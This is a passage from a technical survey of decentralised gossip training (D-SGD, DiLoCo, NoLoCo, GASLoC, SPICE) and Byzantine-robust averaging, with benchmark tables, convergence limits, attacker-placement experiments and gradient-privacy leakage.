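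When nodes leave or fail, the grid is no longer complete, so Ryabinin and colleagues also analyse random groups. If n nodes are split at random into r groups, one round reduces the squared disagreement to an expected fraction (r − 1)/(n − 1) of its previous value. Their paper gives a slightly different formula, which can't be exact because it leaves some disagreement even when all nodes are in a single group.

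The table compares group sizes for 64 nodes. The last two columns assume that each node independently has a 1% chance of failing in a round, and that a node's failure makes its whole group skip the round.

| Group size | Vectors each node sends | Disagreement left, no failures | Chance that a group finishes | Disagreement left, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49% | 98% | 50% |
| 8 | 1.75 | 11% | 92% | 18% |
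| 64 | 1.97 | 0% | 53% | 47% |

Without failures, averaging within groups removes the same fraction of disagreement per vector sent at any group size, from random pairs to a full all-reduce. Failures make large groups less efficient because they are more likely to contain a failed node. At a 1% failure rate, groups of eight lose little of their averaging, while a full all-reduce fails almost half the time.

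Moshpit SGD combines this averaging with local steps. Ryabinin and colleagues proved that it needs about as many iterations as centralised SGD with local steps. Their proof allows nodes to leave during training, but it assumes that at least half remain from one averaging step to the next and that the departures don't change the mean of the parameters much. These assumptions fit interchangeable workers with shared data better than nodes whose data exist nowhere else.

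## How does gossip training compare with all-reduce in practice?

The bounds in the earlier sections imply that gossip removes no more disagreement per byte than a good all-reduce. If gossip trains a model faster, it must do so through fewer successive messages, less waiting or smaller messages. Experiments since 2017 have found such gains on slow or unreliable networks, but much smaller ones on networks with fast links.

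### Early results on slow networks

Lian and colleagues compared D-SGD with several centralised methods in the software frameworks CNTK and Torch. On networks with low bandwidth or high latency, D-SGD was up to ten times as fast. A parameter server is slowed most by low bandwidth, and all-reduce by high latency. A ring all-reduce among 112 machines takes 222 steps, so a delay of one millisecond per message adds 0.22 seconds to every update.

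Assran and colleagues tested stochastic gradient push (SGP), the push-sum version of D-SGD, against all-reduce. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet with 32 machines of eight GPUs each, connected by 10 Gb/s Ethernet. SGP matched all-reduce's accuracy of 76.2% in a third of the time, and reached 77.1% in half the time. On a translation task with eight GPUs, SGP ran about 1.5 times as fast as all-reduce and scored 0.6 points higher on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

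The ImageNet runs used SGP with late messages. With a delay of one or two steps, almost all the communication time overlapped with computation. Some of the speedup may therefore come from this overlap, which all-reduce can also use if the optimiser works with late gradients.

### Why all-reduce stayed in the datacentre

Gossip saves less time when links are faster. In the SPICE paper, Cagnasso and colleagues timed the training of a 551-million-parameter language model on eight GPUs in one machine. With no limit on bandwidth, all-reduce took 23 hours 24 minutes. Gossip took 21 hours 49 minutes when each node exchanged parameters with one random peer per step, and 24 hours 51 minutes with two. Two full exchanges send more data than a ring all-reduce among eight nodes, so the longer time with two peers is expected.

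The small saving came with a slightly worse model. In separate runs to measure quality, one-peer gossip ended with a validation loss of 2.67, compared with 2.63 for all-reduce. Validation loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't trained on. The difference of 0.04 means that perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was about 4% higher with gossip.

All-reduce is also simpler to reason about because it keeps all replicas (the copies of the model that train in parallel) identical. Splitting the same total batch among more replicas therefore leaves the training unchanged apart from rounding. With gossip, the result depends on the number of replicas, the graph and often extra settings.

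### Combining gossip with Adam

Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain SGD. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large its gradients have been. As a result, the network's mean no longer moves by the average gradient, a property D-SGD relies on. Adam's first step, for example, has size η whatever the size of the gradient. Suppose two nodes compute gradients of 3 and −1 for the same parameter in their first step. After an all-reduce, both nodes would use the average gradient, 1, and Adam would lower the parameter by η. If each node instead runs Adam on its own gradient, one lowers the parameter by η and the other raises it by η, so the mean doesn't move.

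Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From promise to practice*, developed a decentralised Adam, DAdam, that works well enough for transformers, the networks behind language models. Each node computes yᵢ, the result of an Adam step from its current parameters xᵢ. It then averages the old parameters and adds its own step:

xᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ + (yᵢ − xᵢ)

As in D-PSGD, the exchange uses the old parameters, so it can run during the gradient computation.

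In the GASLoC paper, Cagnasso and colleagues trained a 551-million-parameter model with 16 replicas. DAdam ended with a loss of 2.73 on a ring and 2.70 on a complete graph, compared with 2.64 for all-reduce. The sparse graph accounts for only a third of the gap between the ring and all-reduce. The rest remains when every node averages with every other, so it must come from the local Adam steps and the way DAdam combines them.

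### DiLoCo and NoLoCo

All-reduce training can also reduce communication by averaging less often. DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts every replica from the same parameters and lets each take many AdamW steps on its own. An all-reduce then averages the replicas' total changes, and a second, "outer" optimiser with momentum applies the result to the shared parameters. Averaging every 30 steps cuts traffic thirtyfold, but all replicas still have to take part in each average.

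Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues (2025), in *NoLoCo*, replaced this global average with averages in random pairs. Let φᵢ be a replica's parameters at the start of a block of local steps, and dᵢ the change it makes during the block. Each pair then averages both quantities, and each member updates its outer momentum mᵢ and its parameters:

mᵢ ← αmᵢ + β · (average d) − γ · (φᵢ − average φ)

φᵢ ← φᵢ + mᵢ

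The β term applies the pair's average progress, and the γ term pulls the two replicas together. The paper prints a minus sign before β, which would move the parameters away from the local result. If the group contains every replica and all start from the same parameters, the γ term is zero and the update is the same as DiLoCo's.

Their largest model had 6.8 billion parameters and trained on about 50 billion tokens, with 16 replicas of four GPUs each. The table gives its validation perplexity (lower is better) on two text datasets.

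| Method | Reddit | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact averaging at every step | 16.1 | 15.7 |
| DiLoCo | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| NoLoCo | 17.5 | 16.6 |

NoLoCo did better than DiLoCo, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging in pairs instead of globally. NoLoCo exchanged parameters every 50 steps and DiLoCo every 100. NoLoCo also splits each replica into stages and sends data through randomly chosen stages of different replicas, which mixes their training further. When Kolehmainen and colleagues varied only the group size on a small model, larger groups did slightly better.

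They also measured speed with a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, using 100 local steps for both methods. At 100 Gb/s, a training step took 1.64 seconds with NoLoCo and 1.70 with DiLoCo. At 100 Mb/s, it took 15.3 seconds with NoLoCo and 61.8 with DiLoCo. This fourfold gap is close to the factor of log₂ 32 = 5 that the paper derives for a tree all-reduce, in which each stage sends the full vector. But a ring all-reduce sends slightly less than two full vectors per node, while a NoLoCo exchange sends two, dᵢ and φᵢ. DiLoCo with an efficient ring should therefore take about as long as NoLoCo when bandwidth is the bottleneck.

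### How GASLoC generalises DiLoCo

GASLoC, which Cagnasso and colleagues introduced in June 2026, makes the link between gossip and DiLoCo more direct. One round has four steps:

1. Replica i starts from xᵢ and takes Hᵢ local AdamW steps, which bring it to yᵢ.
2. It exchanges y with its neighbours for that round.
3. It averages xᵢ − yⱼ over itself and those neighbours. Call the result Gᵢ.
4. The outer optimiser treats Gᵢ as a gradient and updates xᵢ.

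If every replica is a neighbour of every other and all start from the same x, then Gᵢ is x minus the average of all the yⱼ, which is the average local change with its sign reversed. Gᵢ is the same for every replica, so the replicas stay identical and the method is DiLoCo. If the outer optimiser instead has no momentum and a step size of 1, each replica moves to the average of its neighbours' yⱼ. With one local SGD step per round, this is D-SGD.

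On a sparse graph, each difference splits into two parts:

xᵢ − yⱼ = (xᵢ − xⱼ) + (xⱼ − yⱼ)

The first bracket is the disagreement between the replicas, and the second is the neighbour's local change. The outer momentum acts on both, so it speeds up training, as in DiLoCo, and also works as accelerated gossip.

### Losses by graph and number of replicas

Cagnasso and colleagues trained models of 134 million and 551 million parameters on 2.7 and 11 billion tokens of web text. The total batch stayed at about two million tokens, so more replicas meant a smaller batch for each. The table's columns give validation loss by model size and number of replicas. "Random peers" means that the peers change every round.

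| Steps between exchanges | Method | 134M, 8 | 134M, 16 | 134M, 32 | 551M, 8 | 551M, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All-reduce | 3.18 | 3.18 | 3.18 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| 1 | GASLoC, two random peers | 3.19 | 3.22 | 3.28 | 2.64 | 2.69 |
| 1 | GASLoC, one random peer | 3.20 | 3.24 | 3.31 | 2.67 | 2.71 |
| 1 | GASLoC, ring | 3.40 | 3.36 | 3.44 | 2.66 | 2.70 |
| 1 | DAdam, complete graph | 3.23 | 3.25 | 3.30 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
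| 30 | DiLoCo | 3.30 | 3.40 | 3.53 | 2.64 | 2.67 |
| 30 | GASLoC, two random peers | 3.32 | 3.45 | 3.62 | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| 30 | GASLoC, one random peer | 3.34 | 3.49 | 3.66 | 2.67 | 2.81 |
| 30 | GASLoC, ring | 3.32 | 3.45 | 3.81 | 2.68 | 2.79 |
| 30 | DAdam adapted to local steps, complete graph | 3.47 | 3.65 | 3.86 | 2.84 | 2.97 |

With 30 local steps and 32 replicas, the small model's loss rises by 0.35 even under DiLoCo, which averages exactly. Replacing the all-reduce with averaging over two random peers adds another 0.09. Most of the increase therefore comes from infrequent rather than incomplete averaging.

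The ring adds 0.28 to DiLoCo's loss, which makes perplexity about 32% higher. The small model trains for only about 1,300 optimiser steps, so exchanging every 30 steps allows about 43 exchanges. On a 32-node ring with weights of 1/3, plain averaging over 43 exchanges shrinks the slowest-decaying pattern of disagreement between nodes by only 43%. On 8 nodes, the same number of exchanges removes nearly all of it, and the ring does as well as exchanging with two random peers.

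The one-step rows leave out GASLoC on a complete graph. It reached 3.29 with 16 replicas, worse than with one random peer. Plain all-reduce also averages over all replicas and did best, so this result doesn't mean less averaging is better. Cagnasso and colleagues point to evidence that DiLoCo's outer optimiser can do harm with very few local steps.

Retuning also changes the results. In the later SPICE paper, GASLoC with two peers and 32 replicas reached 3.24 on the small model, instead of 3.28, with new settings that included a longer memory in AdamW. Differences of a few hundredths between methods may therefore reflect tuning, even though they are larger than the random variation between runs, which was about 0.01.

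### A worker with a slow connection

GASLoC lets replicas take different numbers of local steps, so a replica with a slow link can compute less and start communicating sooner. Cagnasso and colleagues simulated eight workers, seven with 1 Gb/s links and one with a tenth of that bandwidth. The slow worker took 15 local steps per round when communicating with one peer, or one step when communicating with two, while the others took 30. GASLoC reached a given loss much sooner than DiLoCo in simulated time.

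Their timing formulas explain the gain. At two bytes per parameter, sending the 134-million-parameter model over the slow link takes about 21 seconds. If a local step takes 1.3 seconds, DiLoCo's workers compute for 39 seconds and then wait about 43 for an all-reduce, which sends the equivalent of two models over that link, so a round takes 82 seconds. When each worker communicates with only one peer, the slow worker computes for 20 seconds and communicates for 21, so it finishes at about the same time as the others and the round takes 41 seconds.

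The formulas leave out one delay. The slow worker's partner can't send its new parameters until it finishes its own 30 steps, and sending them over the slow link then takes 21 seconds. This delay reduces the gain unless the method accepts older parameters or skips the exchange.

### Sending fewer parameters to more peers

SPICE, from November 2026, keeps GASLoC's random peers and outer momentum but sends only part of the model. It communicates after every optimiser step. To choose what to send, each replica keeps a memory eᵢ of changes that it hasn't yet sent:

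1. It multiplies the memory by 0.95 and adds the latest change, xᵢ − yᵢ.
2. It divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and selects the 128 entries with the largest remembered change in each block, or 3.125% of the model.
3. For these entries, it sends xᵢ minus the remembered change, and then clears them from memory. All other entries stay in memory.
4. Each receiver averages every parameter over itself and the peers that sent a value for it, and passes the result to the outer optimiser.

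Suppose a parameter is at 1.00, a local step lowers it to 0.98, and the replica has a stored change of 0.04 from earlier rounds. The stored change becomes 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.058, so the replica sends 1.00 − 0.058 = 0.942. Any new peer can use this number immediately because it is a parameter value, whereas CHOCO sends compressed differences.

Cagnasso and colleagues tested SPICE on the same small model with up to 128 replicas. In the main runs, each replica had half as many peers as there were replicas. The table's last row adds the space for the positions of the selected entries, assuming two bytes per value.

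| Method | 8 replicas | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| GASLoC, two peers | 3.19 | 3.21 | 3.24 | 3.31 | 3.37 |
| CHOCO-SGD, complete graph | 3.27 | 3.35 | 3.47 | 3.67 | 3.86 |
| SPICE, four peers | 3.19 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.39 | 3.52 |
| SPICE, half the replicas as peers | 3.19 | 3.19 | 3.20 | 3.21 | 3.23 |
| Full models sent per step in the row above | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 1.75 | 3.5 |

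SPICE's loss barely rises with the number of replicas if each replica also gets more peers, but the extra peers increase traffic. At 32 replicas, SPICE sends less than half as much data as a ring all-reduce, and its loss is only 0.03 higher. At 128, it sends nearly twice as much as all-reduce and still has a higher loss. Limiting each replica to four peers avoids the extra traffic but increases the loss.

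The largest SPICE run trained eight replicas of OLMoE-1B-7B on 26 billion tokens. This mixture-of-experts model has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1.3 billion for each token. SPICE, with four peers and 6.25% of the entries per message, reached a final loss of 2.368, compared with 2.367 for two-peer GASLoC and 2.362 for all-reduce. Its accuracy on two question-answering tests was within the error bars of both. NoLoCo's largest run took roughly ten times as much computation, the most of any gossip run in these experiments, because its 6.8-billion-parameter model uses every parameter for each token and trained on more data.

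### Measured training times

The losses above for GASLoC and SPICE come mostly from simulations in which several replicas shared a GPU. These simulations perform the same calculations as separate machines would, but they don't measure training speed. To measure it, Cagnasso and colleagues ran eight replicas on eight GPUs in one machine and limited the bandwidth between them. The table gives training times in hours and minutes. SPICE used four peers and sent 3.125% of the entries.

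| Method | 134M, no limit | 134M, 1 Gb/s | 551M, no limit | 551M, 10 Gb/s | 551M, 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | 2:05 | 7:08 | 23:24 | 48:40 | 69:38 |
| GASLoC, one peer | 1:38 | 4:03 | 21:49 | 34:28 | 57:04 |
| GASLoC, two peers | 1:47 | 6:01 | 24:51 | 58:22 | 94:20 |
| SPICE | 1:35 | 1:55 | 20:12 | 23:17 | 25:56 |

At 1 Gb/s, SPICE trained the larger model 2.7 times as fast as all-reduce. Full-model gossip with two peers was slower than all-reduce for this model at every bandwidth, so smaller messages account for most of SPICE's advantage. When SPICE trained the small model for as long as all-reduce needed at 1 Gb/s, it processed more text and ended with a 6% lower loss.

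The bandwidth-limited runs also sent data through ordinary network connections instead of directly between GPUs. For the larger model, this change and the 10 Gb/s limit together doubled the all-reduce time, while a further tenfold cut in bandwidth added only 43%. Much of the slowdown at 10 Gb/s therefore probably comes from the change in connection type rather than from the limit itself. The tests added no network delay, so they don't measure the latency advantage that gossip should have over long distances.

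### One global average at the end

Gossip leaves the replicas with different parameters, so the measured quality depends on which model the experimenter evaluates. D-PSGD and GASLoC both output the average over all replicas, and the convergence bounds also apply to this average. Computing the average takes one all-reduce or many rounds of gossip.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning*, measured how much the final averaging of all nodes' models matters when nodes hold very different data. They trained image classifiers on 32 nodes that each contacted one random peer per round with probability 0.2. Before the final averaging, the nodes' own models did little better on the whole network's data than models trained without communication. Averaging raised accuracy sharply, bringing it close to that of federated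 learning.

Averaging works only if the nodes have communicated at least a little. In a similar experiment with 16 nodes that never exchanged parameters, the averaged model's accuracy was close to zero, which can happen when losses aren't convex. Rare exchanges were enough to make averaging work, even though the models remained far from agreement.

Over 300 rounds, each node sends about 60 full models to its peers and about two more for the final average. With an all-reduce in every round, it would send about 600. Zhu and colleagues also found that a limited period of global averaging helps most near the end of training. Their proof that the averaged model can converge at the rate of data-parallel SGD treats part of the disagreement between nodes as useful instead of as error.

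The size of the gain probably depends on how far apart the models are when training ends. In NoLoCo's language-model runs, the spread between models closely followed the step size, so the usual reduction in step size towards the end of training had already brought them closer together.

### Where gossip has an advantage

In a fast cluster, all-reduce gives the best loss and gossip saves little time. On a slow but reliable network, DiLoCo is harder for gossip to beat than all-reduce is, but SPICE's timing tests did not include it. With eight replicas and 30 local steps, DiLoCo sends about 0.06 full models per optimiser step, compared with 0.22 for SPICE. For the 551-million-parameter model, the two reached almost the same loss, 2.64 and 2.65. SPICE did much better on the smaller model, at 3.19 against 3.30, but DiLoCo made only about 43 exchanges in that run. For long runs with few replicas,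 DiLoCo may well be the better choice.

The case for gossip is stronger when workers or links vary in speed, because a global average has to wait for the slowest. Kolehmainen and colleagues simulated 1,024 workers with random step times and 100 local steps between averages. Waiting made DiLoCo about 20% slower than NoLoCo, not counting communication time.

Cagnasso and colleagues tested uneven links on real hardware by dividing eight replicas into three groups, as if at three sites, and limiting each connection between the two largest groups to 100 Mb/s for five minutes. All-reduce, running with failure-recovery software, couldn't complete most of its updates. SPICE kept about two-thirds of its normal speed. When replicas stopped waiting for late messages after a fixed time, SPICE kept 86% of its speed, but each update used on average only 2.5 of the four messages it had requested. The test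 didn't measure how much the missing messages would raise the loss if the slowdown lasted for a whole training run.

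## How many malicious nodes can a network withstand?

Faulty software, corrupted data or an intruder can make a node send false values. The theory treats all three as one worst case, the Byzantine node.

### The threat model

Byzantine nodes may send anything, including different messages to different neighbours, and may collude. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) also assumes that they know everything that happens in the network. Honest nodes follow the algorithm but don't know which neighbours are Byzantine. Because Byzantine nodes can also stay silent, honest nodes must proceed without waiting for every message.

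The goal changes too. The network now tries to minimise the average loss of its h honest nodes only:

f_H(x) = (1/h) · Σ fᵢ(x), summed over honest i

Even this goal cannot be achieved in general. *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (Sundaram and Gharesifard, 2016) considers algorithms that always find the exact minimum when every node is honest. It proves that if the convex losses can be almost anything, a single Byzantine node can steer any such algorithm to a point of its choice, undetected, just by following the algorithm with false data. In the three-node line with targets 0, 3 and 9, for example, node 3 can act as if its target were 27 without sending any message that looks wrong. The network then settles around 10, although the honest nodes' average loss is lowest at 1.5.

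### Why plain averaging fails

An attacker needs even less care against plain averaging. Suppose four nodes form a ring with weights of 1/3. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 start at 0, and node 4 always reports 10.

| Round | Nodes 1 and 3 | Node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.44 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 7.12 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 9.03 | 8.63 |
| 20 | 9.89 | 9.84 |

Node 4 influences its neighbours' values but never changes its own in response, so the nodes can only reach consensus at 10. Node 2 also converges to 10, even though it has no link to node 4.

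Gradient steps only partly counteract the attacker's pull. If each honest node has the loss ½x² and η = 0.1, nodes 1 and 3 settle at 7.5 and node 2 at 6.5, although all three losses are lowest at 0. With η = 0.01, these values rise to 9.7 and 9.5, respectively. A smaller step reduces the bias from uneven data but makes this attack stronger. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that if the step size shrinks to zero, the honest nodes converge exactly to the attacker's value on any graph where the attacker's messages can reach every honest node, directly or through other nodes.

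### Why the count of Byzantine nodes isn't enough

In a complete graph, all positions are equivalent, so only the number of Byzantine nodes matters. In a 16-node ring, two adjacent Byzantine nodes leave the 14 honest nodes connected in a line. If the two are on opposite sides of the ring, they split the honest nodes into two groups of seven that can exchange information only through Byzantine nodes.

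*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) therefore distinguishes a limit on the number of attackers in the whole network from a limit on the number next to any one honest node. Gaucher and colleagues use a weighted version of the second limit, where b is the largest total averaging weight on any honest node's links to Byzantine neighbours. If every link has weight 1, b is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest node has.

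Attackers can stop honest nodes from agreeing even when those nodes are directly linked. Gaucher and colleagues prove this with a network of three groups, A, B and C. In a small version, each group has four nodes, all linked to one another, and each node is also linked to two nodes in each of the other groups. Suppose the nodes in A hold 0, those in B hold 10, and those in C are Byzantine and report 0 to A and 10 to B.

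A node in A receives 0 from C and 10 from B. It would receive the same values if C were honest and B Byzantine. In that case all honest nodes would already agree on 0, and a reliable algorithm would have to leave them there. The node can't distinguish the two cases, so it must stay at 0. By the same reasoning, the nodes in B must stay at 10. More rounds don't help, because C can keep sending each side the values that an honest group agreeing with that side would send.

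Larger groups don't stop the attack either. It still works with 100 nodes in each group and the same number of links between groups, when an honest node has 101 honest neighbours and only two Byzantine ones.

### The limit and the one-third rule

To turn this into a general limit, Gaucher and colleagues require only that an averaging algorithm reduce the honest nodes' mean squared distance from their original average by some fixed factor.

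Whether an algorithm can promise this depends on the honest subgraph, which consists of the honest nodes and the links between them. Write a_H for its algebraic connectivity, which counts as zero if the subgraph isn't connected. The theorem states that no algorithm can give the guarantee on every graph with a given a_H and b unless

a_H > 2b

The three-group network is exactly at this limit. If each node in A has the value 1 and each node in B has the value −1, every honest node differs by 2 from each of its two neighbours in the other honest group, so the Laplacian multiplies each value by 4. This is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, so a_H is 4, and b is 2.

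For a complete graph, the condition reduces to the familiar rule that fewer than one-third of all nodes may be Byzantine. With h honest nodes, f Byzantine nodes and links of weight 1, every honest node has f Byzantine neighbours, so b = f. The Laplacian of the honest subgraph multiplies any vector whose entries sum to zero by h, so a_H = h. The condition is then h > 2f, which is equivalent to f < n/3 because n = h + f. A complete network of ten nodes can therefore withstand three Byzantine nodes but not four.

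Sparse graphs do much worse by this measure. If one node of a 16-node ring is Byzantine, the other 15 form a line with a_H = 0.044, far below the required 2. A hypercube of any size also falls short with a single Byzantine node, because a_H is then at most 2(n−1)/n. If every honest node in a large network has d honest neighbours, a_H can't be much above d − 2√(d−1), a standard limit for expanders. Each honest node then needs at least seven honest neighbours to withstand even one Byzantine neighbour. Most of the graphs that keep communication low in D-SGD therefore have too few links for this guarantee.

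Gaucher and colleagues also give a practical averaging rule that works whenever a_H > 4b, which on a complete graph means that fewer than one-fifth of the nodes are malicious. The true limit for practical rules under this kind of guarantee lies between the two thresholds, but Gaucher and colleagues leave its exact value open.

The theorem shows that for each pair of values with a_H ≤ 2b, some graph fails, so a guarantee stated only in terms of a_H and b can't cover any such pair. A particular graph with a_H ≤ 2b may still be protected by properties that these two numbers don't capture.

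Weaker attackers also allow stronger guarantees. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) aims for exact convergence when fewer than half of the nodes are Byzantine and the honest subgraph is connected. The three-group network meets both conditions, so the result must rest on a further assumption about the attackers. The paper describes attacks with Huber's contamination model, in which a limited share of the observations comes from an arbitrary distribution.

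### Earlier conditions on the graph

LeBlanc and colleagues had studied a rule for nodes that each hold a single number. Each node discards up to F of the received values above its own, starting with the largest, and up to F of those below, starting with the smallest. It then averages the rest with its own value. An attacker can't pull honest nodes outside the range of their starting values, but the nodes may fail to agree.

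Ordinary connectivity doesn't determine whether they will. Take groups A and B from the example above and remove C, so that all eight remaining nodes are honest. The graph is 5-connected, meaning that splitting it requires removing at least five nodes. With F = 2, every node discards both of its neighbours in the other group as extreme, so the groups stay at 0 and 10 forever, even with no attacker present. But if nodes know the whole graph and can relay messages along separate paths, connectivity of 2F + 1 is enough against F attackers who must send the same value to all their neighbours.

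Whether the local rule works depends on the graph's r-robustness. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside that group. If each honest node has at most F Byzantine neighbours, the rule brings the honest nodes to agreement exactly when the honest subgraph is (F+1)-robust. Some node then always keeps at least one useful neighbour outside its group after discarding others.

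This condition can hold when the spectral condition fails. Suppose we start with a triangle of honest nodes and keep adding honest nodes, each linked to the previous two. The resulting strip is 2-robust at any length, so its nodes reach agreement even if each has one Byzantine neighbour. At 100 nodes, a_H is only about 0.005, which is too small for the spectral condition.

The two results are compatible because they concern different guarantees. LeBlanc and colleagues guarantee that the honest nodes will agree on a value within the range of their starting values, but that value can be a poor estimate of the average. If honest nodes start at 0, 3 and 9, their mean squared distance from the average of 4 is 14. If an attacker leads them all to 9, they agree, but the mean squared distance rises to 25.

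Sundaram and Gharesifard added gradient steps to the same rule for convex losses of one parameter. If each honest node has at most F Byzantine neighbours, the graph is (2F+1)-robust and the step sizes shrink slowly enough to zero, the honest nodes come to agree on a value between the smallest and largest of their own minimisers. That shared value may never settle, though. In one example, three honest nodes have the loss x², a fourth has (x − 9)², and a fifth node is the attacker. While the attacker sends values close to those of the three, they discard the fourth node's value as the largest, and all the honest nodes drift towards 0. When the attacker sends a value above the fourth node's, the three discard the attacker's value instead, and the honest nodes move towards a point between 0 and 9. By switching back and forth, the attacker keeps the shared value moving forever.

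Guarantees of this kind require more nodes as the model grows. Gaucher and colleagues note that, with d parameters and f Byzantine nodes, step-by-step averaging needs at least (d+2)f + 1 nodes to ensure agreement inside the region spanned by the honest starting points. A model with a million parameters would need over a million nodes to withstand one attacker. *Scalable Distributed Optimization of Multi-Dimensional Functions Despite Byzantine Adversaries* (2024) proves agreement for a filtering method on sparse graphs, but assumes that the graph is ((2d+1)F+1)-robust. No graph is more than about n/2-robust, so the same model would need over four million nodes. Gaucher and colleagues avoid this dependence on d by requiring only a smaller squared distance.

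### Why different data leave an error

An honest node with unusual data can look exactly like an attacker. Suppose ten nodes on a complete graph have quadratic losses of equal curvature. Seven have their minimum at 0 and three at 10, so the average loss is lowest at 3. Suppose also that the algorithm must withstand up to three Byzantine nodes, and guarantees that the honest nodes will agree on a value within the range of their own minimisers. If the three nodes at 10 were Byzantine, the other seven would have to agree on 0. The seven can't tell whether those three are honest, so they agree on 0 instead of 3 even when all ten are honest.

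Suppose instead that the three nodes are Byzantine and send messages as if their minimisers were at 10. All honest minimisers are then at 0, so the algorithm must return 0. It receives the same messages in both cases, so it also returns 0 when all ten nodes are honest, which ignores three honest nodes' data and misses the right answer by 3.

Sundaram and Gharesifard prove this for general graphs, where a small F can still allow a large loss. One of their networks has a fully connected core of 3K nodes and K outer nodes, each linked to three core nodes of its own. Each core node has only one outer neighbour, so with F = 1 all K outer nodes could be Byzantine at once, and the algorithm has to be able to ignore that quarter of the network.

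For non-convex losses, Gaucher and colleagues bound the error of D-SGD with robust averaging. The part due to gradient noise falls as 1/√T, but a multiple of the heterogeneity ζ² remains however long training runs, and it grows as b approaches the limit. An upper bound can't show that this remaining error is unavoidable, but the argument with ten nodes shows that some error is unavoidable, at least for algorithms with that guarantee.

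If all honest losses have the same minimiser, each node could find it alone, whatever the others send, so attackers could at worst deprive it of the speedup from working together. Nodes with different data have more to gain from working together, but they also find it harder to check what they receive.

### Where the attackers sit

The limits above take the attackers' positions as given. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, asked which m nodes an attacker should take over. They score a set of Byzantine nodes by its exposure, the total averaging weight that flows from it to the average honest node over T rounds:

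(1/h) · Σₜ Σᵢ Σⱼ (Wᵗ)ᵢⱼ, with t from 1 to T, i honest and j Byzantine

Every column of Wᵗ sums to one, so any of the Byzantine nodes' weight that doesn't reach honest nodes goes back to Byzantine ones. Attackers are therefore best placed where little of their weight returns to them. This favours well-connected nodes, which have small self-weights, and nodes that are far apart.

Fifty nodes, five of them Byzantine, trained a small image classifier on MNIST for 30 rounds of plain averaging. In one attack, the Byzantine nodes added a large fixed vector to their parameters. In the other, they planted a backdoor by training on images with a white square in the corner, all labelled 0. The table compares placing the Byzantine nodes at random with choosing their positions by exposure. It gives the accuracy that honest nodes lost under the first attack, in percentage points, and the share of marked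 images that they misclassified as 0 under the second.

| Graph | Accuracy lost, random | Accuracy lost, chosen | Backdoor, random | Backdoor, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of cliques | 18.2 | 21.2 | 39% | 44% |
| Dragonfly (densely linked groups) | 19.8 | 20.8 | 41% | 45% |
| Scale-free (a few hubs) | 14.1 | 20.5 | 20% | 60% |
| Uneven communities | 16.1 | 21.3 | 27% | 65% |
| Core and periphery | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17% | 61% |
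| Links between nearby nodes | 15.2 | 20.6 | 32% | 49% |

The position of malicious nodes mattered most on graphs where nodes differ most in their number of links. On the ring of cliques and the dragonfly graph, where all nodes have similar positions, random placement was nearly as harmful as deliberate placement. Choosing the nodes with the most neighbours worked well on the scale-free graph but no better than random placement on the graph of nearby nodes. The averages come from five runs, and some backdoor figures vary by ten points or more.

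The attackers' position in the graph also affects how strong a defence appears. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated an earlier test of BALANCE, a rule by which each node rejects models that differ too much from its own. Four of the 20 nodes were attackers, and moving them raised the backdoor attack's success rate from 39% to almost 100% on a random graph, and from 16% to 82% on a ring.

Many guarantees assume a cap on the number of Byzantine neighbours per node, and whether that cap holds also depends on the attackers' positions. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) points out that a cap below the total number of Byzantine nodes makes sense only if their positions are random. Attackers who choose their positions could all surround the same honest node. With five attackers and about four or five neighbours per node, as in the experiments above, they could cut a typical node off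 completely. Spreading out increases exposure under plain averaging, but it keeps the number of Byzantine neighbours per node low, so the attackers' best positions depend on the defence.

In mobile networks, nodes may also rely on one another's reports to learn which nodes are connected. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who invent links or hide honest neighbours, and so influence which nodes a node chooses to learn from before it has examined any model.

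### What a curious neighbour can learn

A node can also be semi-honest, meaning that it follows the algorithm but tries to work out its neighbours' data from their messages. In D-SGD, node j sends xⱼ − ηgⱼ, so a neighbour who knows xⱼ and η can calculate the gradient gⱼ. This is easy in the first round, because all nodes usually start from the same parameters.

In the three-node example from the first section, all nodes start at 10 with η = 0.1, and node 1 sends 9.0. Node 2 can compute node 1's gradient as (10 − 9.0)/0.1 = 10 and, given the form of the loss, node 1's private target as 10 − 10 = 0. It can repeat this in later rounds because it is node 1's only neighbour and so has every value that node 1 averages. When a node has several neighbours, its gradient is harder for any one of them to compute after the first round.

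Gradients of neural networks can be just as revealing. If the first layer is fully connected and the minibatch contains one example, each unit's weight gradient equals the input multiplied by that unit's bias gradient. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the input exactly, as long as the bias gradient isn't zero. A larger minibatch mixes the gradients of several examples, which makes the inputs harder to recover.

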